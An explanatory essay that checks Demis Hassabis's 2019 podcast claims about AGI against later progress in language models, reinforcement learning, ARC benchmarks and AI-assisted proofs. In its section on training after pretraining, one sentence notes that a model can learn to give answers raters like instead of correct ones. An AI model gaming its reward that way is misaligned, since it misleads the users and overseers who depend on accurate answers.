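# What Demis Hassabis said about AGI on DeepMind: The Podcast in 2019, and how it has held up

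## The 2019 series and the claims it made

*DeepMind: The Podcast* is a documentary series about artificial intelligence (AI). The mathematician Hannah Fry presented its first season, eight episodes released in August and September 2019. The season was about DeepMind, a London research company that Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded in 2010 and sold to Google in 2014. The company's goal was artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with the full range of human mental abilities. In the first seven episodes, DeepMind's researchers explained their work to a lay audience. In the eighth, Fry interviewed only Hassabis, the chief executive. DeepMind's episode page, *The Podcast* (2019), dates that episode to 17 September.

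Hassabis did not mention language models in the interview, but the field soon turned to them, and they brought AI to the general public. He talked about games, the brain and scientific discovery, and described how his company would behave. Enough time has passed to check much of what he said.

### Who made the series

DeepMind commissioned the series, according to the credits in its transcript of the last episode, *Demis Hassabis: The interview*. Whistledown, the production company, lists the client as Google on its page *DeepMind: The Podcast*. Fildes and Christie (2019) wrote in the launch announcement, *Welcome to the DeepMind podcast*, that DeepMind had worked with Fry for twelve months to choose the topics. They wanted to show people without a technical background what AI researchers do all day. They also acknowledged that the series mostly featured DeepMind's own staff, which they called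 a practical decision. Of the 23 interviewees listed on the episode pages, 20 worked at DeepMind.

DeepMind paid for the series, which portrayed the company sympathetically. Fry did challenge Hassabis, asking whether publishing research gave away his advantage and whether anyone could stop bad actors from misusing it, but she asked few follow-up questions. She closed the series by telling listeners that she was normally a sceptic, but that a year of visits had made her an optimist about AI.

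DeepMind's podcast site has a full transcript of Hassabis's interview. Searches turned up no transcripts of episodes 1 to 7, so the summaries here rely on DeepMind's episode pages. The first episode, *AI and neuroscience*, covered what brain research and AI can learn from each other, with Hassabis, Matt Botvinick, Jess Hamrick, Greg Wayne and Koray Kavukcuoglu. The second, *Go to Zero*, covered DeepMind's board-game programs, with Hassabis, Botvinick, the lead researcher David Silver and the chess masters Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan. *Life is like a game* was about video games, with Silver, Kavukcuoglu, Oriol Vinyals, Max Jaderberg and Raia Hadsell. *AI, Robot* covered robotics and safety, with Hadsell, Jackie Kay, Murray Shanahan, Victoria Krakovna and Jan Leike. For *Out of the lab*, on eye disease, protein folding and energy use, Fry met the eye doctor Pearse Keane and DeepMind's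 Sandy Nelson and Sims Witherspoon. Verity Harding, Lila Ibrahim, William Isaac and Silvia Chiappa discussed ethics and fairness in *AI for everyone*. The seventh episode, *Towards the future*, was about the search for a general-purpose learning system, with Kavukcuoglu, Hadsell, Shanahan, Trevor Back and Hassabis.

Two of the eight episodes were about games and none was about language. When the podcast returned in 2022, the second episode of the new season was about language and large language models.

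### Two lines of research in 2019

The main methods Hassabis was counting on all use neural networks, which are programs made of many simple connected units. Training adjusts the strength of the connections to improve the output.

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system takes an action, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to collect more reward over time. The American Mathematical Society's *Diving into the DeepMind podcast* (2019), a listener's summary of the first episode, gives the example of a program that beats Atari games such as *Space Invaders*, mainly by learning from its earlier games and maximising its rewards.

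DeepMind specialized in this, and by September 2019 its results were impressive. AlphaZero had learned chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) from the rules alone, by playing millions of games against itself with a win or a loss as the only reward. It then beat the strongest existing programs at all three. AlphaStar played *StarCraft II*, a video game in which players cannot see the whole map and may need, by DeepMind's count, as many as 800 clicks a minute. It first imitated records of human games, then improved by reinforcement learning against copies of itself, and in January 2019 DeepMind showed it beating a top professional. All these games have fixed rules and a clear winner, which most of life lacks. Hassabis acknowledged to Fry that such systems were "still quite nascent" and "not yet properly general purpose".

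A language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to each word, or fragment of a word, that might come next. Training compares those probabilities with the fragment that actually came next and adjusts the network to make that fragment more likely. To write, the model picks a fragment, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, in 2017. Most earlier designs processed text one word at a time and tended to lose information from earlier in the passage. A transformer processes a whole passage at once and calculates, for each word, how much weight to give every other word. Computers can do most of this work in parallel, which makes it practical to train on enormous amounts of text.

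The results here were promising but modest. Google's BERT, from October 2018, was a transformer trained to predict missing words. With some further training it set records on tests of reading comprehension, but it was no use for writing. OpenAI's GPT-2, from February 2019, was trained on about eight million web pages and could continue an opening line for several plausible paragraphs, though it often repeated itself or drifted off topic. OpenAI held back the largest version for fear of misuse and had not yet released it when the Hassabis interview came out.

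Neither model could keep up a conversation for long. Anyone comparing AlphaStar with GPT-2 in September 2019 had fair reason to think that research on games was more advanced than research on language. The two lines of research also overlapped, since AlphaStar's network used a transformer to keep track of the units on the battlefield.

### What Hassabis said

His view of how to reach AGI owed much to his own life. At 13 he was second in the world at chess for his age group, and at 16 he was designing computer games, including *Theme Park*. He then studied computer science at Cambridge and took a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience at University College London. There he found that the hippocampus, a part of the brain already known for its role in memory, is also critical for imagination. He told Fry that he had picked these subjects with a company like DeepMind in mind.

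The transcript contains nine statements specific enough to check or to use as a yardstick.

1. By AGI he meant a machine able to handle more or less "the full spectrum of cognitive tasks that humans can", and to do so no worse than people. Hassabis offered this as "one reasonable definition" and said there was no agreed one.
2. He was waiting for three things: a scientific discovery "of Nobel prize-winning level", the ability to "converse with us in a naturalistic way", and the learning of abstract concepts. These were "big signposts on the way", and all of them were abilities "that we're nowhere near yet".
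3. The brain is "the only existence proof we have" that anything can be intelligent at all. DeepMind used it for inspiration, as a source of new algorithms, and for what he called validation, as evidence that an algorithm was worth pursuing.
4. Games were DeepMind's "main vehicle for proving out our AI algorithms" and "the logical way to go about building AI". He granted that his background might have "biassed" him towards them.
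5. He hoped that DeepMind, "using an AlphaZero like system", would find much better materials for energy. His examples were a battery 50% more efficient, at a tenth of the price and with ten times the life, and a solar material twice as efficient as current ones.
6. He hoped that researchers would "in the next few years have a much better understanding of these systems", and said that "we may even have some mathematical proofs" about how to limit them.
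7. Scientists, regulators and wider society would need to agree on "the rules of the road", as biologists had done for embryology and gene editing. That was the coordination "we're going to have to have over the next decade".
8. On openness: "we've always published everything we've done". He added that the field had to consider whether free exchange was still right where research had "potentially dangerous applications".
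9. DeepMind had "committed that we won't do certain applications", and he named "military and surveillance". Others should not do them, in his view, and "we certainly wouldn't do it ourselves".

DeepMind used the argument about validation to decide where to spend its money. Reinforcement learning came out of engineering and operational research, but Hassabis said that scientists discovered in the 1990s that the brain uses a form of it too. Since the brain is a general intelligence, reinforcement learning can plausibly be a component of one. Research rarely works the first time, and a laboratory can justify persisting through poor results if it knows that a method "must work" eventually. Hassabis wanted to borrow the brain's algorithms and overall architecture rather than copy it neuron by neuron, on the grounds that silicon and living tissue have different strengths.

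The argument is a sound reason not to give up on a method that the brain uses. But it is no reason to expect that method to be the quickest, and it does not apply to methods with no known counterpart in the brain, which might work just as well. A laboratory that used the argument to judge every method could miss a faster one.

The materials in item 5 were part of a larger plan. Hassabis kept a working list of a dozen or two "root node problems", scientific questions whose answers would open up many others. Clean, cheap energy was one. He pointed out that desalination already works but takes more energy than poor countries can afford, so cheap energy would also largely solve the shortage of fresh water.

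His statements about conduct depended on DeepMind's lead, though he did not list that as a condition. He was relaxed about publishing because he thought a company that innovates fast enough is already an idea or two ahead by the time its rivals read the paper. He expected other companies to follow DeepMind's example on ethics "given that we're in the lead technologically", adding "for the moment". He asked why anyone would listen on ethics to a group that was not among the technical leaders. By this reasoning, a company that fell behind would have less influence over its rivals and more to lose by publishing.

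### How to score the claims

The nine statements are of different kinds, so they shouldn't all be judged by whether they came true. A forecast is about what will happen. A route idea is about which methods will work, and it can be right even if the forecast made alongside it is wrong about the timing. A commitment is about what the company will do, and the company can keep or drop it however the technology develops. The definition of AGI is the standard for judging the others.

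| Claim | Kind | Time limit in 2019 | What would bear it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three signposts (2) | Forecast | None, only "nowhere near yet" | Each ability arrives before AGI, and takes many years to do so |
| Batteries and solar materials (5) | Forecast; its method is a route idea | None | An AlphaZero-like system finds a material far better than those in use |
| Understanding networks (6) | Forecast | "The next few years" | Researchers can explain much more of what networks compute, ideally with proofs |
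| Rules of the road (7) | Forecast | "The next decade" | Scientists, governments and the public settle on common rules |
| The brain as guide (3) | Route idea | None | Leading systems depend on methods that neuroscience suggested or supported |
| Games (4) | Route idea | None | Methods that researchers developed in games do important work in leading systems |
| Open publication (8) | Commitment | None | DeepMind goes on publishing its main results |
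| No military or surveillance work (9) | Commitment | None | DeepMind stays out of both |

Five labels cover the outcomes. "Borne out" means the thing happened, the method worked or the company kept its word. "Partly" means a weaker version of the claim came true, or only one half of a two-part claim did. "Not borne out" means events went the other way, or a time limit passed before the claim came true. "Abandoned" means the company gave up a commitment, and "open" means events have not yet settled the claim.

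Some of the sorting is a matter of judgement. Item 7 is closer to a statement of need than to a prediction. In item 8, Hassabis described and defended a habit of publishing but did not promise to continue it, and he hedged it in the same interview. It belongs with the commitments because he presented publishing as "the right way to do science", and a company that later stopped would be going back on a principle. Items 5 and 6 are hopes, and a failed hope is a smaller error than a failed confident prediction. The labels therefore record what happened but are weak evidence of how good a forecaster he was.

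The claims are hard to judge mainly because most have no deadline. Hassabis gave no date for AGI, and a prediction without a date can stay open forever. Only two of the nine claims have any time limit. "The next few years" is vague, though five years, to September 2024, is a generous reading. "The next decade" runs to September 2029, so the claim about rules cannot finally fail before then. The phrase "nowhere near yet" has no number attached, so the only way to test it is to see how soon the abilities appeared.

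Hassabis gave no date partly because Fry never asked for one. She asked what the threshold for AGI was and how he would know when he was done, and he answered with the signposts. The closest he came to a date in that interview was a passing remark that "something like AI" was on the way "in the near future". When Fry did ask, in March 2022, he said he "wouldn't be super surprised" to see AGI "in the next decade or two", according to *DeepMind: The Podcast—Excerpts on AGI* (2022), a collection of quotations on the forum LessWrong. The same collection quotes Legg, his co-founder, as saying that he had always put the chance at about 50-50 for somewhere around 2030. Fortune (2023) reported that by May 2023 Hassabis thought AGI could be "just a few years, maybe within a decade away".

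## 2019 to 2022: conversation arrives through language models, not through games or brain science

Natural conversation was the first of Hassabis's three signposts to arrive. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, about 38 months after the interview, and anyone with a web browser could hold a long and fluent conversation with a computer. ChatGPT was a language model, built mainly from a very large transformer and a great deal of text.

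### How predicting text becomes conversation

Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model, is practice at predicting the next fragment of text, or token. The goal is to make one number, the loss, as small as possible:

L = −(1/T) Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here x₁, x₂ and so on are the T tokens of the passage, and p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token, given the tokens before it. A model that always gave the actual next token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

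Suppose the passage comes from a web forum, where someone complains that a phone won't turn on and the reply begins "Have you tried". The model gives "charging" a probability of 0.40, "holding" 0.25 and "turning" 0.15, and spreads the other 0.20 over the rest of its vocabulary. The real reply continues with "charging", so this token adds a penalty of −log 0.40, or about 0.92, to the sum. If training raised the probability to 0.50, the penalty would fall to 0.69. A model based only on how common each English word is might give "charging" 0.0001, for a penalty of 9.21.

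To cut its loss from 9.21 to 0.92, the network has to learn that phones run on batteries and that people often answer a complaint with a suggestion. The web is full of interviews, forum threads and film scripts, and the network is trained in the same way on every word of them. The trained model can then write an answer to a new complaint. If it gives "charging" a probability of 0.40, then "it" 0.70, then a question mark 0.90, it will produce that whole ending about one time in four (0.40 × 0.70 × 0.90).

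Next-word prediction avoided a problem that had kept DeepMind close to games. Hassabis said on the *Dwarkesh Podcast* in early 2024 that games had suited the company partly because a win or a score makes an obvious reward, while the right reward for a real-world task can be much harder to define. Nobody has a scoring rule for good conversation, but next-word prediction doesn't need one because the text supplies the right answer at every step.

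### From GPT-3 to ChatGPT

OpenAI described GPT-3 in May 2020. Its parameters, the adjustable numbers that set the strength of a network's connections, numbered 175 billion, up from 1.5 billion in GPT-2. The training text grew from 40 gigabytes to 570. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes the two models as the same kind of transformer, apart from a change in the pattern of attention, which is how much weight the model gives some words when processing others.

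Researchers at the time usually took a pretrained model and trained it further on thousands of examples of each task. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested GPT-3 without changing its parameters. They typed in an instruction, often with 10 to 100 worked examples, and let the model continue the text. One of their tests, CoQA, is close to a conversation. The system reads a passage and answers a series of questions, many of which make sense only in light of earlier ones. GPT-2 had scored 55 out of 100, while GPT-3 scored 81.5 with no examples and 85 with several. GPT-3 still did poorly on QuAC, another test built from dialogues.

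*The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) noted that GPT-2 mostly lacked this ability to pick up a task from a few examples. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), which summarised a workshop on GPT-3, reported that researchers there found it remarkable that the ability had come merely from more parameters and more text.

DeepMind announced its own language model, Gopher, in December 2021. Gopher had 280 billion parameters. DeepMind tested it on 152 tasks, and it beat the best earlier language models on most of those where a comparison was possible, with big gains in reading comprehension and small ones in logic and mathematics. It could also hold a fairly coherent conversation when given a suitable prompt, although DeepMind had not trained it specifically for dialogue.

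Three months later a DeepMind team under Jordan Hoffmann showed that Gopher was too large for the computing power used to train it. With a fixed amount of computing power, a laboratory can train a large model on less text or a smaller one on more. Earlier work at OpenAI had favoured size, recommending that a laboratory with ten times the computing power make its model 5.5 times bigger and use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann's team trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and found that model size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion, so a laboratory with ten times the computing power should increase both by a factor of about 3.2.

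By that rule, the big models of the day had been trained on far too little text. Gopher had been trained on about one token per parameter and GPT-3 on fewer than two. The team then trained Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter. This took about as much computing power as training Gopher. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60%, and was much cheaper to run because it was a quarter of the size. DeepMind, which had talked about games in 2019, had made one of the main discoveries about how to train language models.

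OpenAI made ChatGPT by further training a successor of GPT-3 on sample conversations and on people's judgements of its replies. Users no longer had to phrase a request as a passage for the model to continue. A million people signed up within five days of its release. ChatGPT made things up, sometimes with great confidence, but Hassabis's signpost was natural conversation, and he had not required it to be reliable.

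### A controlled test

Popularity is poor evidence that a conversation is natural. The best-known formal measure is the Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. Jones and Bergen ran the standard version and first released their results in 2025 (*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, 2026). An interrogator had five minutes to exchange typed messages with a person and a program at once, and then had to pick the person. If interrogators can't tell the two apart, they will pick the program half the time.

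The participants were 126 students in San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that recruits paid participants. They took turns as interrogator and human partner. After exclusions, 1,023 games remained. Some models received only background facts and a brief instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others also received the persona of a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. To check that the interrogators were paying attention, Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s.

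| Program | Students, 5 minutes | Prolific, 5 minutes | Prolific, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | not run |
| GPT-5 with persona | not run | not run | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | not run |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | not run |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | not run |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |

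The percentages show how often interrogators took the program for the human. With the persona, they chose GPT-4.5 as the human more often than the real people it was up against. The 15-minute games, with 205 new participants, met the objection that five minutes is too short.

The result is limited by its dependence on a persona, without which GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA. But a chatbot that nobody has told to hide what it is will give itself away for reasons unrelated to how well it converses, so passing the test is in one respect harder than meeting the signpost. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. That makes the result weak evidence of intelligence, but small talk is close to the right material for testing natural conversation.

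Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, repeated the test in Finnish, expecting the model to fail because it had been trained on much less Finnish than English. They let ChatGPT 5.2 write its own instructions, so the result did not depend on a persona tuned by researchers. The games lasted 30 to 100 minutes. Of 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 wrong and 3 undecided. The judges often wrongly took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human. Thirty-six verdicts are too few to rule out that Finns have modest skill at spotting the machine. Segersven and Henttonen also mention other versions of the Turing test that had different results.

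### Was "nowhere near yet" wrong?

Hassabis's phrase was a fair description of the systems of 2019. GPT-2's text drifted off topic within a few paragraphs, and the model correctly answered only 4% of the questions in Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries.

Hassabis's "nowhere near" failed as a forecast, because few listeners would have taken it to mean three years and two months. If the standard is passing the Turing test, the date could be 2025, when Jones and Bergen released their results. Even so, five and a half years is a short wait for an ability that Hassabis had listed beside a Nobel-level discovery.

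GPT-2 had been public for seven months when the interview came out, which counts somewhat against him. The largest transformer language models had grown from about 100 million parameters to 1.5 billion in under a year, and each increase in size had brought better text. OpenAI bet that the trend would continue. But it did not publish its measurements of how smoothly the loss falls with model size until January 2020, and the workshop on GPT-3 shows that specialists were still surprised after the bet had succeeded. The evidence available in September 2019 did not show that conversation was close, but it was good enough to make "nowhere near" too confident, and a careful forecaster would have said that nobody knew how close it was.

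The conversation signpost is therefore rated "partly". The ability arrived before AGI, as Hassabis expected, but it did not take many years. It also turned out to be a poor guide to how far away AGI was, since he was still saying in early 2026 that AI systems were not close to it.

### How DeepMind's view changed

The second season of the podcast came out in early 2022, between the releases of DeepMind's language models Gopher and Chinchilla. Its episode on language, *Speaking of intelligence*, appeared on 25 January, ten months before ChatGPT. Fry talked to five DeepMind researchers, including Geoffrey Irving and Laura Weidinger, about whether teaching language to a computer could be enough to create AGI. The episode notes mention "extraordinary progress" with large language models and serious ethical problems, and list OpenAI's page on GPT-3 and DeepMind's announcement of Gopher as further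 reading.

Language had become one possible route to AGI, but DeepMind had not dropped its older ideas. The same season had an episode on robots and whether intelligence needs a body, and another, *The road to AGI*, on the theory that trial and error might be enough to get there.

By 2024 Hassabis was surprised by how well large models worked. He told Patel that they were "almost unreasonably effective for what they are", and he used the phrase again when he returned to Fry's podcast that August. The notes to Google DeepMind's *Unreasonably Effective AI with Demis Hassabis* (2024) list conceptual understanding and abstraction among the abilities that had emerged unexpectedly. Abstract concepts had been another of his 2019 signposts. He told Patel that the models had "clearly got some form of concepts and abstractions", and that about five years earlier he would have guessed this needed another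 algorithmic breakthrough, "maybe more like how the brain works". He still thought neat, explicit concepts would need one, but the models seemed to learn implicit concepts by themselves.

He was also surprised by how much a model could learn about the world from text alone. Many researchers had assumed that a system needs grounding, meaning some contact with the things that words refer to, which is one reason to train it in games or robots. Hassabis guessed that the people who rate a model's replies may pass on some of their experience of the real world through the ratings, or that language may contain more grounding than linguists had thought.

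His plan for reaching AGI changed accordingly. He told Patel that it made no sense to ignore the knowledge people had already put on the web, and that he expected large models to be part of the final system, with planning and search added on top. He was firmer in *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (2026), a conversation with his Google colleague James Manyika. He said there was "no doubt" that such models would form the backbone of any future AGI, although one or more further breakthroughs might still be needed.

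### What the brain contributed

Hassabis had looked to the brain for both inspiration and validation, but it inspired little in the design of language models. They owe a lot to the simplified models of nerve cells behind all neural networks, though those date from the 1940s. The Google team that designed the transformer in 2017 wanted a translation system that would train faster on parallel hardware, and argued for the design on those grounds. Its key component, attention, came from earlier work on translation. Dzmitry Bahdanau devised that version in 2014, drawing on his own experience more than on neuroscience. He has traced the idea to translation exercises at school, where his eyes went back and forth between the two texts.

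Hassabis gives brain science somewhat more credit. He told Patel that attention and experience replay, in which a program learns again from stored memories of earlier play, were among the ideas that owed something to an understanding of the brain. DeepMind did publish a system in 2014, modelled on human sight, that looked at one part of an image at a time. But Hassabis said this influence came in "the earlier days" of modern AI and called it inspiration "in a soft way". None of the steps from GPT-2 to ChatGPT needed a new idea from brain science. The inspiration half of the claim scores "partly" because of ideas that were already in use by 2019.

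A very good example of validation is a study of dopamine that Hassabis co-wrote with Will Dabney and other colleagues at DeepMind and Harvard, published in *Nature* in January 2020. Dopamine is a chemical that certain brain cells release when a reward is better than expected. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program predicts the average reward. In the distributional version, which DeepMind researchers had developed in 2017 and tested on Atari games, it predicts the whole range of possible rewards. If a lever gives a mouse either 2 drops of juice or 10, with equal chances, the average is 6, an amount the mouse never gets. A distributional learner keeps many predictions, some low and some high, so a reward of 5 drops would be better than a prediction of 3 but worse than a prediction of 9.

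Dabney's team looked for this pattern in recordings from single dopamine cells in mice that received rewards of varying, unpredictable size. Some cells switched from below-normal to above-normal firing at small rewards and others only at large ones. If every cell had worked from the same average, all of them would have switched at the same size of reward. The team could roughly reconstruct the range of rewards the mice had been getting from these differences between cells. Engineers had found a method that worked, and the brain appeared to use something like it, which is what Hassabis had meant by validation.

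Language models got this kind of support from neuroscience only in late 2021, more than a year after GPT-3 appeared. James Whittington, Joseph Warren and Timothy Behrens reported that a modified transformer, trained on navigation tasks, developed units that behave like place and grid cells, which animals use to keep track of where they are. They also showed that the transformer's mathematics is close to that of an existing model of the hippocampus, the region Hassabis had studied for his doctorate. The link is striking, but the transformer needed a different way of encoding position to show it, and similar mathematics does not prove that the hippocampus works like a transformer.

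The verdict on validation is also "partly." Validation gave DeepMind a sound and growing reason to keep believing in reinforcement learning, but it did not help DeepMind identify language models as the route to conversation.

Ideas now pass mostly from AI to neuroscience. On 24 November 2026 the podcast released an episode in which Fry and the neuroscience researchers Maria Eckstein and Kim Stachenfeld discussed using AI to study the human mind. Stachenfeld's best-known work, from 2017, had already used an idea from reinforcement learning to explain the activity of cells in the hippocampus. Some people still expect the brain to provide new ideas for AI. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* (2025) suggests that the variety of the brain's cells and the complexity of its networks could show engineers how to improve AI. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience gave AI its start.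 What happens now?* (2026) is an interview with the neuroscientist David Sussillo, who has spent almost two decades at Google Brain and Meta. It presents the two fields as having drifted apart, with AI likely to help neuroscience in the short term, while neuroscience might help AI much later.

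## 2023 to 2026: reinforcement learning returns, and AI makes discoveries

While language models were becoming the dominant approach to AI, some of DeepMind's researchers continued to argue that trial and error could be enough to produce general intelligence. In 2021 David Silver, who had led the work on AlphaZero, published "Reward is Enough" with Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton. They proposed that perception, memory, language and social skill could all arise in an agent that only learns to collect more reward, provided its environment is rich enough. They gave the example of a squirrel, which has to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them and hide them from rivals to stay fed. They argued that a good enough learner with food as its only reward would therefore develop all of those abilities.

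Raia Hadsell, DeepMind's director of robotics, was not convinced. "It's hard to design rewards", she told Fry in February 2022, according to the *DeepMind* excerpts on LessWrong. She found it hard to imagine a single reward that would drive a system to learn everything else. Silver replied that almost any reward might be enough in a complex enough environment, but he called this a hypothesis and said he could not guarantee that powerful enough learning algorithms exist.

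Hadsell's objection was the practical one, since most human work has no score to learn from.

### A stage after pretraining

Reinforcement learning came back as a second stage of training, after a model had learned from text. OpenAI had already used some of it for ChatGPT, turning people's judgements of replies into a reward and using an algorithm that its researchers had tried out on Atari games and simulated robots in 2017. But human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, and a model can learn to produce answers that raters like instead of correct ones. In 2024 laboratories began to rely much more on problems whose answers a program can check. OpenAI's o1, released that September, was the first well-known result. OpenAI said little about how o1 worked, but in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a full method for training such a model.

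In one step of DeepSeek's method, the model receives a mathematics problem and writes several answers, each with its working. Say it writes eight. A program compares each final answer with the known solution and gives a reward r of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. If two are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 0.433. Each answer then gets a score, called its advantage:

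A = (r − average) / standard deviation

The two correct answers score (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and the six wrong ones score (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. Training makes the network more likely to produce each fragment of the correct answers, in proportion to 1.73, and less likely to produce each fragment of the wrong ones, in proportion to 0.58. A cap limits how much one training step can change the model. Nobody marks which lines of the working were good, but over thousands of problems, habits that appear more often in correct answers, such as checking a result, become more common.

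If all eight answers are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing. The method therefore needs a model that is already right some of the time. A network with random settings and a vocabulary of 50,000 fragments would produce a particular three-fragment answer about once in 125 trillion attempts.

DeepSeek applied the method to a pretrained model without first showing it any worked solutions, and called the result DeepSeek-R1-Zero. It tested the model on the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong school students in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. The average score rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, or to 77.9% in the version of the paper that *Nature* published later that year. The answers also grew much longer during training, although the model wasn't rewarded for length. Because the reward depended only on the final answer and the layout, the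 model's working often mixed English and Chinese.

In April 2025, Silver and Sutton made a bigger claim for the approach in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, arguing that high-quality human data was running out and that imitation could not take a system beyond what people already know. Their main example was AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that started from about 100,000 formal proofs by mathematicians and generated 100 million more by trial and error, using a proof checker to verify them.

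That month Silver also gave Fry a better answer to Hadsell's question. A person would state a vague goal, such as being healthier, and the system would choose measures to optimise, perhaps including resting heart rate, then adjust the combination in response to the person's feedback. Fry pointed out that the lowest possible heart rate is zero. Silver thought human feedback would catch such failures, but he did not claim to have solved the problem. His proposal based the reward on what a person wanted, whereas in 2022 he had said that almost any reward might do.

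The games claim rates "partly" because Hassabis had said two things about games, and only one has held up. Games were a good place to test algorithms, and descendants of methods tested there are now important parts of the leading systems. But he had also called games "the logical way to go about building AI", and that has not held up. DeepSeek-R1-Zero got its language, its general knowledge and its starting score of 15.6% from text. Reinforcement learning has turned out to be very valuable, but it came after learning from text, which the 2019 series hardly mentioned.

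### Abstract concepts

Two months after Hassabis's interview, François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published a test that suits his second signpost well. Each puzzle in ARC, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, shows a few pairs of coloured grids, with one grid in each pair from before a change and one from after. The solver has to work out the rule, for example that the largest shape turns red, and apply it to a new grid. The rules vary from puzzle to puzzle, so the solver has to learn a concept from a handful of examples.

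Chollet and colleagues reported in May 2025 that OpenAI's o3, one of the best reasoning models of the time, scored 3% on a harder second edition, ARC-AGI-2. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% on it. Chollet's foundation, ARC Prize, had released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, a set of small interactive games without instructions, in which the player has to discover even the goal. People could solve all of them, but the best models then scored under 1%. By November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 79% and GPT-6.2 Astra 70.3% on the standard test setup. Astra scored 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models.

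The 30-point gap between Astra's two scores shows how much depends on the software around a model. Laboratories have also treated ARC as a target for years, which probably inflates the scores. Still, a model cannot get from 3% to 95.8% on unseen puzzles by remembering answers.

This signpost is "borne out". The ability took six or seven years to reach this level, which fits "nowhere near yet", and Hassabis does not think AGI is here. The date is less certain than the one for conversation, because he had already credited language models with implicit concepts in early 2024.

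### A discovery of Nobel-prize level

In October 2024, Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared half of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. The other half went to David Baker for designing new proteins. DeepMind trained AlphaFold on structures that biologists had worked out in the laboratory, and has since used it to predict the shapes of about 200 million proteins.

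The Nobel Prize doesn't meet Hassabis's signpost, because he had asked for a machine that itself "comes up with" the discovery, and the committee honoured people for building a tool. Similarly, Frits Zernike won the 1953 physics prize for a new kind of microscope, and nobody credits the microscope with a discovery. DeepMind's researchers chose the problem, knew what a solution would look like and designed the network around it.

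The results of autumn 2026 are much closer to what he described. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of seven "Millennium" problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) noted that OpenAI had written the whole result in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

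On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with the company's model Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line. If they do, a known formula gives the number of primes up to x with an error not much larger than √x.

The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it on four grounds:

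1. The statement is the standard one in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts have vetted it.
2. The code compiles without errors, and dozens of people have reproduced this.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement.
4. Several separate proof checkers accept the proof, including two that come with their own proof that they cannot accept a false one.

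Sutherland (2026) adds in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length Alpöge's account of the work, which credits both him and Claude. Alpöge decided to combine two ideas from a simpler setting and found the right place to apply them. Then, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The argument builds on one by Sergei Stepanov, which handles a version of the problem for polynomials by counting how many times over a function vanishes. Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to that repeated vanishing. Claude suggested imitating it with a long chain of operations called theta lifts, about √X of them for a sum of length X. Alpöge singled this out as the line that would astonish his colleagues.

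The cognitive scientist Marcus (2026) argued in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!* that AI could not have produced the proof alone. He also pointed out that mathematics has Lean and a library of two million lines, while medicine and business have nothing similar. His complaint that nobody had reported any new technique fits poorly with Alpöge's account of the theta lifts. But he is right about the human guidance, which makes the Riemann proof an imperfect example of a machine making a discovery.

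A less famous result from four days later is a better one. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices, or square tables of numbers, takes about n³ steps by the school method. Researchers had brought the exponent down to about 2.37, and many expected that it could fall to 2. In October, OpenAI published a method with exponent 9/4, which Shpilka (2026) soon worked out in explicit form in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. On 24 November, OpenAI released a proof that no method can do better. This makes the old conjecture false, as Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. For n = 10,000, the school method takes about a trillion multiplications. The new theorem puts the minimum at half of n^(9/4), or 500 million, whereas an exponent of 2 would have suggested a number closer to 100 million.

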